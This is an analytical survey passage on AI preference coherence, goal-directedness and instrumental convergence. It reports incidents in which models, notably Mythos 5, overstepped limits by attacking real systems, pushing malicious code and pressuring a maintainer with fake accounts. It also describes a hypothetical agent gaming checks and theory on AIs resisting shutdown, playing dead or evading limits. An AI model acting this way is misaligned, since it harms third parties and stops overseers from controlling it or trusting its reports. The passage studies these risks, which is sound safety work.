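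In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of small, earlier-generation models in two ways, from their short decisions about everyday dilemmas and from the order of the arguments in their longer answers. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

An action may be poor evidence of an agent's preferences because the agent chose badly. Suppose putting 2 points into a shared fund now would save the group 10 points in the last round of a game. A player who keeps the 2 points may be selfish, or may not have thought ahead to the last round.

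Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. One part of their model describes how much a player cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The other describes how the player fails to act fully on those preferences, whether by discounting later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating its last move, choosing imprecisely or acting at random. They estimate both parts together from the player's moves in three games about sharing costs and resources.

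Abels and colleagues also gave the same language models 15 standard tests of social preferences. The preferences measured by these tests didn't consistently predict how the language models played the games. But when Abels and colleagues fitted their own model to one game, it predicted play in the others with some success. This suggests that the language models had some stable preferences across games that the standard tests didn't capture. These may not have been the language models' own preferences, because the researchers had told them to play 24 characters with specified priorities.

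### Judging on someone else's behalf

A model can have coherent preferences of its own and still be inconsistent about what a user wants. Travel and shopping assistants increasingly rely on models to judge what users want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked either for the most the person would pay for one item or how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

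Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for a morning flight listed at $300, and up to $460 for a direct flight listed at $380. The morning flight would leave the person $100 better off and the direct flight $80, so the direct flight would have to be $20 cheaper to match the morning flight. But when asked to compare the two, the model answers that the direct flight could cost $15 more and still match the morning flight. The two answers differ by $35 and favour different flights.

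Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind in all three domains. They compared averages over repeated answers, so the disagreements weren't just noise. The disagreements resemble people's preference reversals over gambles. They are a serious problem for an assistant that calculates a customer's utility function from such answers. But they are weak evidence about the model's own preferences, because the model may just be bad at pricing things for other people.

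### How a model can pass one test and fail another

Much of the disagreement comes from how close the options are. Suppose a model can only sort outcomes into ten equally large classes, from terrible to wonderful. It always prefers an outcome from a better class and picks at random within a class. Two random outcomes fall in the same class 10% of the time. A utility function predicts half of those choices and all of the others correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Choices among three random outcomes can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) only if all three come from the same class. That happens 1% of the time, and a quarter of those cases are circular, so the overall rate is 0.25%.

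These figures are close to the 94.4% that Zhou and Ackerman measured and the rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the largest models. Yet within any class this model has no consistent preferences. Real models are surely better, but the example shows that a wide range of outcomes makes coherence easy. "An asteroid impacts Earth" and "You receive a kayak" are both in the *Utility Engineering* set, and any sensible ranking puts them far apart. Neighbouring steps of a ladder, or two jokes from a list of 50, are much harder to rank consistently.

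But a narrow range of options isn't always harder to rank. The investments Buchanan and Foster used differed only in return and risk, so a simple rule for trading one against the other is enough to rank them all. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no such rule, so the choice between one pair can depend on different considerations from the choice between another.

If a model has one ranking and some noise, averaging many answers will reveal what it prefers. But if it switches between conflicting rankings, the average may match none of them, and a user who asks once will get an answer from whichever ranking is active at the time. Both possibilities are compatible with a high score for predicting the model's choices, because that score mostly reflects the easy comparisons.

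### Does coherence grow with capability?

On wide-ranging questions, more capable models have more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found this trend in stated preferences, and Wang and colleagues found it again when models had to answer the questions they chose. Across the 20 models Wang and colleagues tested, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between an index of capability and the rate of circular choices was −0.67.

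Part of this arises because weaker models tend to favour whichever option is listed first, or whichever is listed second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that did this most, the correlation for questions weakened only to −0.60, but for work tasks it was just −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. They prefer the results for all 20 models, because a circle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the worry is exploitation, since a trader could choose the order of the options. But a model can stop favouring options by their position without its values becoming more coherent.

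Harder tests show no steady improvement with model size. On the ladders, GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Letting a model reason raised its score by 17 to 33 percentage points, and the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger ones without it. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, the number of rankings a model used also had no simple relation to its size. Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking in three of the four tasks, but the slightly larger Qwen 3.6 35B used nearly three rankings in two of the tasks.

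The trend on wide-ranging questions may largely reflect better understanding. If the imaginary model could sort outcomes into only five classes, 1% of its choices among three outcomes would be circular. With 20 classes, the figure would be 0.06%. A model could improve this much by learning more about what each outcome involves, without coming to care more about any of them.

This supports a limited form of Krueger's thesis, in which more capable models give more coherent answers about their preferences. It is much weaker evidence that they increasingly pursue those preferences, since Zhou and Ackerman's incentives had little effect. It also doesn't show that capability itself produces the coherence. Developers train their models to behave as a helpful assistant with a fairly steady character, and they may have become better at this as the models became more capable. Wang and colleagues had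 no access to the models as they were before that training, so they couldn't tell which preferences it had created.

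## When capable models fail, do they fail like agents with the wrong goal?

An AI that misbehaves may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't want, or it may just be erratic. An agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same direction every time, because it is pursuing the same goal, while an erratic one should fail differently from one attempt to the next.

### Ranking animals, people and companies

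In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested his suspicion that smarter things behave less coherently. He recruited 14 people he knew, who all had or were working towards a PhD. Some of them drew up a list of 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. A second group ranked the list by intelligence, and a third ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building very capable AI was unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal.

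The rankings can't support that conclusion. Only 11 people took part, and those who ranked coherence disagreed widely. Their instructions also combined several ideas, including whether a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but that doesn't mean Google is working against itself. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may also find it harder to see the purpose of a clever entity's actions.

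Even with an accurate ranking, we would know little about danger. If 40% of the work in a company of 1,000 people serves the same purpose, that purpose gets the work of 400 people, compared with five in a five-person firm where everyone agrees perfectly.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these impressions with a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

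Error = Bias² + Variance.

Squared bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over every question q in a test:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance(q) / Σ Error(q).

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its average answer is right and all its errors are scatter.

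For multiple-choice questions, let y be the right answer, f the probabilities the model gives the options in one attempt, and f̄ a geometric average of those probabilities over many attempts. The main version of the measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(a‖b), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. Squared bias is D(y‖f̄), and variance is the average of D(f̄‖f). Two other ways of measuring the error gave similar results.

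This kind of incoherence is unrelated to the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent with circular preferences violates those axioms but can still make the same choices every time, with no variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions covered hard science, general knowledge and AI safety, including some about a model's instinct for survival. They also used SWE-bench, where they recorded which checks each attempted software repair passed. Open-ended versions of the safety questions had no right answer, so for those they measured only how much the answers varied.

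On every test, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

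Telling a model to reason longer, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, because it divides variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. For example, if squared bias is 0.10 and variance is 0.30, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to 23%. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

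The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy general knowledge questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

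### When a better model scores as less coherent

Suppose an improved model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Its answers now differ less from one attempt to the next, and its total error has dropped from 0.40 to 0.06. But its error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 67%, because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

This happens automatically when outcomes can only be right or wrong. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, a model that fails at a task with probability q has squared bias q², variance q(1 − q) and total error q. Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − q, which is its success rate. When a model's success rate improves from 90% to 99%, its error-incoherence also rises from 90% to 99%.

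Over a whole test the measure is more informative. Suppose two models each get 90% of answers right on 100 questions of this kind. One always fails the same ten questions, and the other fails each question one time in ten. The first has an error-incoherence of 0% and the second 90%. This difference matters because asking again would help with the second model's failures but not the first's. It still doesn't show whether either model has a wrong goal, because someone who has misremembered a chemical formula will also make the same mistake every time without wanting anything unusual.

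The opposite error is also possible. A coding agent's only goal might be to appear to have finished. In one attempt it deletes a failing check, in another it fakes the output, and in a third it hides an error message. Its code passes different checks each time, so it might score as incoherent even though it pursued the same goal every time.

### What the critics said

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on an AI safety forum, objects that the term "incoherence" suggests much more than the share of error due to variance. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal against people's interests. A rock would count as extremely coherent by the same measure.

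The post also objects to the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The smaller networks in the bowl experiment had more bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else.

Hägele and colleagues also argued that we shouldn't expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort, because optimisers are a tiny fraction of all possible systems of its kind. But systems that write grammatical English are a tiny fraction too, and language models write it because developers train them to. Developers are also putting great effort into AI that can stay on course through long tasks.

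A reply from the paper's side agreed with some of the criticism. It said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the experiments measured, which is different from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt go together. It also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent AI. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and the blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

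Others in the discussion defended the research. One argued that an AI that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong objective should fail consistently, because it will usually know the best way to get what it wants. Mostly inconsistent failures would then be evidence that a model is not this kind of AI. This argument is reasonable for an AI that pursues its goal openly. But an AI that was hiding its goal during tests would try to give the right answers, so its remaining errors would probably be ordinary mistakes.

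The result for reasoning length holds up better than the claims about model size, but its cause is uncertain. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer that takes two steps of reasoning to reach and two others that take ten. Short attempts that go wrong will all give the same answer, while long ones will be split between the other two. Longer reasoning would then be associated with more varied wrong answers because of how the question is built, even if it didn't make the model more erratic.

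The choice of tasks limits the conclusions even more. Choosing the wrong answer to a science question wouldn't help a model achieve an unwanted goal, so a test made of such questions is unlikely to reveal one. Hägele and colleagues say the training and intended objectives probably didn't differ much on these tasks. They worry that where the two do differ, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would more reliably do what it had been trained to do.

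### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Another approach is to ask how hard a model tries. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have poor eyesight, and the score that MacDermott and colleagues give it is the same either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved:

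Goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average from acting at random, and R* is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Random choices give an average of 15 cm. If a model's abilities would allow 17.5 cm and it averages 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

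To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The model couldn't see the blocks and had only noisy measurements, which it could repeat any number of times. They first asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the tallest estimated heights.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. An instruction to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

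Making too little effort in this way can look like randomness. A single measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. If a model measures a 9 cm block and a 9.5 cm block once each, it will judge the shorter one to be taller about 35% of the time. With nine measurements of each, this falls to about 13%. The model that measures once will build different towers on different attempts because it consistently stops measuring too soon.

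The models ranked similarly across four main tasks, and mostly similarly in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, so goal-directedness in this sense seems to be a fairly stable trait. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how models pursue goals set by the user, not goals they might have acquired in training. They also point out that training to keep answers short could explain some of the measurements the models failed to take.

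In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for distractions as well as lack of effort. They had GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, navigate grids of open squares and walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the destination, did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to get through a door, it succeeded every time.

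When the grid had a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of attempts. It reached the destination slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

The model's tendency to move toward the key is a small, systematic error, as one would expect from a misplaced goal. Presumably it has encountered many keys that were worth collecting and learned to go for them, much as the maze program learned to head for green doors. But Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity contained only a rough map of the grid, and that its moves broadly fitted this map. Some moves that seem to ignore the destination may therefore be reasonable given the model's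 inaccurate map.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

A model can start with the right goal and later lose it, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift in language model agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The agents faced competing goals, or had to pursue a different goal for a while as a step towards their own. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course.

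Agents have since become steadier. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal well under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in its direction instead of returning to the original goal.

An agent that held its goal independently of the text it was given should have kept that goal after the handover. These agents seem to have inferred their goal partly from the record of earlier actions. That makes them easier to lead astray, and it also means that keeping to a goal isn't simply a matter of capability. But a steadier agent with a harmful goal would be more dangerous, because it would be better able to pursue that goal through a long task.

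### Real incidents in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from an invented target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. In July it had attributed the incidents largely to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was a simulation.

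The evidence was clearest for Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model chose its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from 11%, the model said that its target might be real, but it acted outside the test about as often as before. It abandoned the planned upload to the real library only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

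In a separate test in July, the same model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* about this test in October 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

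They replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

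Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. As with the essays that models wrote for imaginary sponsors, a model's answers poorly predicted what it did during a task.

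### A wrong goal, or a task pursued too far?

Mythos 5 behaved fairly consistently in these replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found the model started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI test, compared with 0–13% for three other models. By the right-or-wrong formula, its error-incoherence at that point was only 17%.

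A model that attacked in 13% of replays would have an error-incoherence score of 87%, and one that attacked once in 1,000 replays would score 99.9%. These scores would be the same whether the attack was a confused accident or a skilful operation lasting many hours. Error-incoherence is therefore a poor guide to rare, serious failures, where it matters most how well the actions within a single attempt fit together.

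The models were quite purposeful in their attempts. When Mythos 5 was blocked, it tried one route after another, as a goal-directed system would, but everything it did served the task it had been given. A model with its own goal might have used its access for something else or carried on after completing the task. Anthropic found no sign of either.

Mythos 5 might seem to have given more weight to finishing its task than to avoiding harm to people. Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance its target is real, and that an attack is certain to complete its task. If it attacks to satisfy stable preferences, it must count the harm as at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as bad as finishing is good. A model with that trade-off would have the wrong goal in an important sense, even if finishing its tasks were its only goal.

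However, another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the trade-off wasn't stable. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. An agent that weighed the task against its limits in a fixed way would have no reason to give the same instruction less weight a few steps later. Mythos 5 seems to have had some regard for limits, but this affected its behavior less as its own recent actions filled its context.

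The cause is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that rewards finishing tasks, but they describe their evidence as indirect. They point out that Mythos 5's invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training runs, but it didn't become more common as training went on. The company couldn't identify a single root cause.

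Other models behaved better, though not always for reassuring reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 and the later Claude models attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer, mostly stopping because they judged an attack harmful or outside the task. But they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

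## Which dangers depend on an AI being rational?

A common reason to fear a capable AI with an unintended goal is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five of these means in 2012: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and gaining resources. Writers often group them as power. If the claim is right, we can expect an AI to resist shutdown and compete with people for resources even if we don't know its final goal.

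### Where rationality enters

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. The first is that having certain things, such as resources, would raise an AI's chance of reaching its goal. This can be true however badly the AI reasons. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee is more likely to bring it if it stays on, even if it has never considered this. The second is that AI will pursue these things. For that, an AI must have goals, recognise what would help it reach them, and act accordingly. Thorstad notes that many arguments for the second claim assume something like expected utility maximisation.

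Being rational may also help an AI achieve its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Omohundro with the point that a rational agent does better than a non-rational one in almost any situation. One exception is when others treat the agent worse because they know it is rational, as a blackmailer might target someone who calculates that paying is cheaper. Another is when the agent's goal includes being irrational. So instrumental convergence supports Krueger's thesis that AI becomes more rational as it becomes more capable, but only for an AI that is already rational enough to pursue what would help it.

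### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of instrumental convergence by counting goals. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go through a hall to a workshop or a garden, where it will stay. Its reward at each moment depends only on where it is, and it maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to being off, the workshop and the garden. Being off gets the 10 in two of them, so the robot switches itself off in those two and stays on in the other four. If there were 99 rooms instead of two, and every final state had a different reward, being off would be best in only 1% of cases.

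The general theorem applies when the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, with the states relabelled. For any reward function, at least half of the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states make the choice with more options at least as good as the other. Turner and colleagues measure power as the average reward an agent could get across many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that is off gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the better of two rooms gets 2/3.

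In some environments, seeking power isn't best for most goals. In another of their examples, one route gives the agent access to three final states and the other to two of those three. The first route gives it more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second is best for two thirds of reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

The result also depends on how much the robot values later rewards. If it cares only about the next moment, it compares being off with being in the hall, and each has the higher reward half the time. Turner and colleagues add that real agents rarely act optimally and often can't see the full state of the world, so the theorem doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

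### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, shuffling which outcomes have which utilities can make it favour B. If n different shuffles always do this, and never turn different starting assignments of utilities into the same one, then at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A.

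Their example has the same structure as the robot's choice. Pac-Man can die by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The table shows how often different ways of choosing favour survival across the six assignments of utilities 10, 5 and 0:

| How Pac-Man chooses | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
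| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational (β = 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random from all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these methods gives Pac-Man a two-thirds chance of survival, averaged over the six assignments. This is because Pac-Man survives in two of the three outcomes, and each method treats the outcomes alike except for their utilities. The tendency to survive therefore doesn't come from rationality. An agent with circular or incomplete preferences could also be retargetable, since retargetability doesn't require any of the four axioms.

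But all these versions of Pac-Man can reliably reach the outcome they pick. Even the random one picks a destination at random and then goes there, rather than choosing each move at random. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN couldn't find its way out of the first room, so placing a reward outside that room couldn't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable, because agents trained with them can reach more outcomes.

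It also matters whether the agent cares about outcomes or about its own actions. Suppose that in Montezuma's Revenge the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If an agent's utilities are randomly assigned to the moves themselves, it will choose one of the other four moves 80% of the time and die. If they are instead assigned to what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, it will usually climb down, because staying alive lets it reach far more screens.

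The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always makes the same choice. An AI that always shut down on request, whatever its task, would be safe in this respect even if it were otherwise highly rational. But an AI that is merely inconsistent may still tend to avoid shutdown if it is competent and its choices depend on the outcomes it is aiming for.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources first.

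Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI has random desires about how the world turns out. In a single choice between two acts, the AI is equally likely to favour either one, even if one of them would destroy it. In more complicated choices, he finds that the AI tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later.

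The bias against chance appears when there are at least three acts. Suppose one act has a certain result, while each of two others could lead to any of a huge number of results. The expected utilities of the uncertain acts will usually be close to average, because good and bad results cancel out. The certain act will therefore be the best of the three about half the time, instead of a third. (It will be the worst about half the time too.)

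The bias towards preserving desires is contested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The bias towards having more choices later is the closest to power-seeking, but Gallow thinks the two are different. Thorstad reports that Gallow argues disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

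In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He treats power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an expected utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose it, and is almost certain to if it extends the range in every direction. Survival usually offers a wider range than destruction, because an agent that survives could normally do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed.

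Gallow's and Tarsney's results conflict less than they seem to. Gallow finds no bias in a one-off choice between two acts, but does find one in choices that open up further choices, which are the kind Tarsney considers. Tarsney also concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither option gives more power in his sense. He thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

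*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the direction of an AI's incentive from assumptions about its persistence, without having to establish which goals are likely. It concedes that this derivation doesn't show how strong the incentive is, so it can't predict what the AI will do.

### From seeking power to catastrophe

Thorstad mainly objects that catastrophe requires an AI to pursue power so far that it permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that scenarios based on instrumental convergence tend to imagine an agent with one overriding goal.

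One of Thorstad's three criticisms of the theorem by Turner and colleagues is that the theorem mainly concerns whether an AI would avoid shutdown, not whether it would seek to disempower anyone. Avoiding shutdown is an important part of the argument for catastrophe, because a power-seeking AI's goals would matter less if people could easily switch it off. But avoiding shutdown doesn't explain why the AI would want so much power.

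He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can move between but never leave. For the robot, an engineer could add 98 different screensavers to run after shutdown. By the counting method, one of these would then be best for 98% of goals, so developers could remove the danger by adding screensavers. It seems more plausible that a sensible AI would see that the screensavers are much the same, and that counting states doesn't predict its choice. The counting argument depends on how one divides the world into states, which is a serious weakness. Tarsney's result for survival avoids this problem because it compares ranges of options without counting them.

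Thorstad's third criticism is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Training might likewise make some goals much more likely than others.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial reply. Suppose training determines an agent's goal only for situations it has met, and the goal is otherwise picked at random from those that fit its training. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or reach n other states that it can keep returning to. If it is patient enough, it will avoid shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of its possible goals, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

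Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it met in training. Their reply still relies on a random draw, which Thorstad doubts. He thinks a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to pick up a crude goal. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up research.

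What a model says when asked about an action is weak evidence of whether it would take that action. In simulations in 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a software project, although when asked it said an attack would do harm. But it was pursuing an assigned task, not control over humanity. Thorstad is right that the step from seeking some power to seeking control over humanity needs its own argument.

### Artificial stupidity

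If some of the danger comes from rationality, a developer might try to make the AI less rational. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger observes that irrationality can be a form of capability control, making an AI safer by limiting what it can do. For example, a developer could make the AI short-sighted or restrict the hypotheses it can consider. If such limits held, people might be able to build very intelligent and useful AI that they could still control. The main problem would then be getting everyone to use the limits.

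Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy made a proposal of this kind in *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its makers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. They surveyed the limits of human thinking and recommended which ones to build into a general AI. They also suggested restricting its computing power and memory.

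These limits mostly make an AI less competent and may not change its goals. An AI with a human memory could still pursue one goal for years, and 10,000 copies of it would make a large workforce with a single purpose. A limit also helps only if it affects an ability the AI would need in order to do harm. Slow arithmetic, for example, wouldn't stop it from persuading people. Short-sightedness is more likely to help, because an AI that cares only about the next moment has no general reason to avoid shutdown.

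### Would the flaws protect anyone?

An AI could have many biases and still outcompete people. Krueger imagines AIs that are like superintelligent humans, full of cognitive biases but much better than people at getting what they want. Suppose an AI investor would earn 10% a year but loses a fifth of that to inconsistent trades, leaving 8%, while its human rivals earn 5%. After ten years, the AI's $100 has grown to $216 and its rivals' $100 to $163. People could exploit the AI's biases, as amateurs do with a blind spot in the Go program KataGo, but they would have to find those biases first.

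Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that these risks increase partly because people give more capable systems more important work and check it less. An AI's inconsistent preferences won't prevent this if customers never notice them.

An AI can also cause harm by being inconsistent. If a program handles 10,000 requests a day to tidy up files, and it misreads one in 1,000 as permission to delete them, it will cause ten accidents a day. Its developers can't prevent these accidents by correcting a bad goal, because the program doesn't have one.

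A more rational AI might even be easier to predict, if people know its goal. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N steps on average in the first setting. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

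This guarantee holds only for an AI whose behaviour follows from a known reward, which excludes even a near-optimal agent if its goal is unknown. For a language model whose behaviour doesn't follow from a known reward, Gunter and colleagues can only put an upper limit on how quickly the chance of failing to shut down rises as the inputs change.

An AI's inconsistency offers some protection against long plans. If an AI has a 95% chance of keeping to its plan at each step, and a single lapse ruins the plan, it will complete three steps 86% of the time but 50 steps only 8% of the time. This protection disappears if the AI can notice and repair its lapses.

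A limited AI might also overcome its limits. It could correct some of its own flaws, though probably not those that shape what it considers a flaw. It could also get around a limit without changing itself. Some simulated robots, for example, seemed to store information in the position of their arms, and an AI that forgets everything overnight could leave itself notes. Krueger adds that random changes and competition might push AI past limits that it would never choose to cross.

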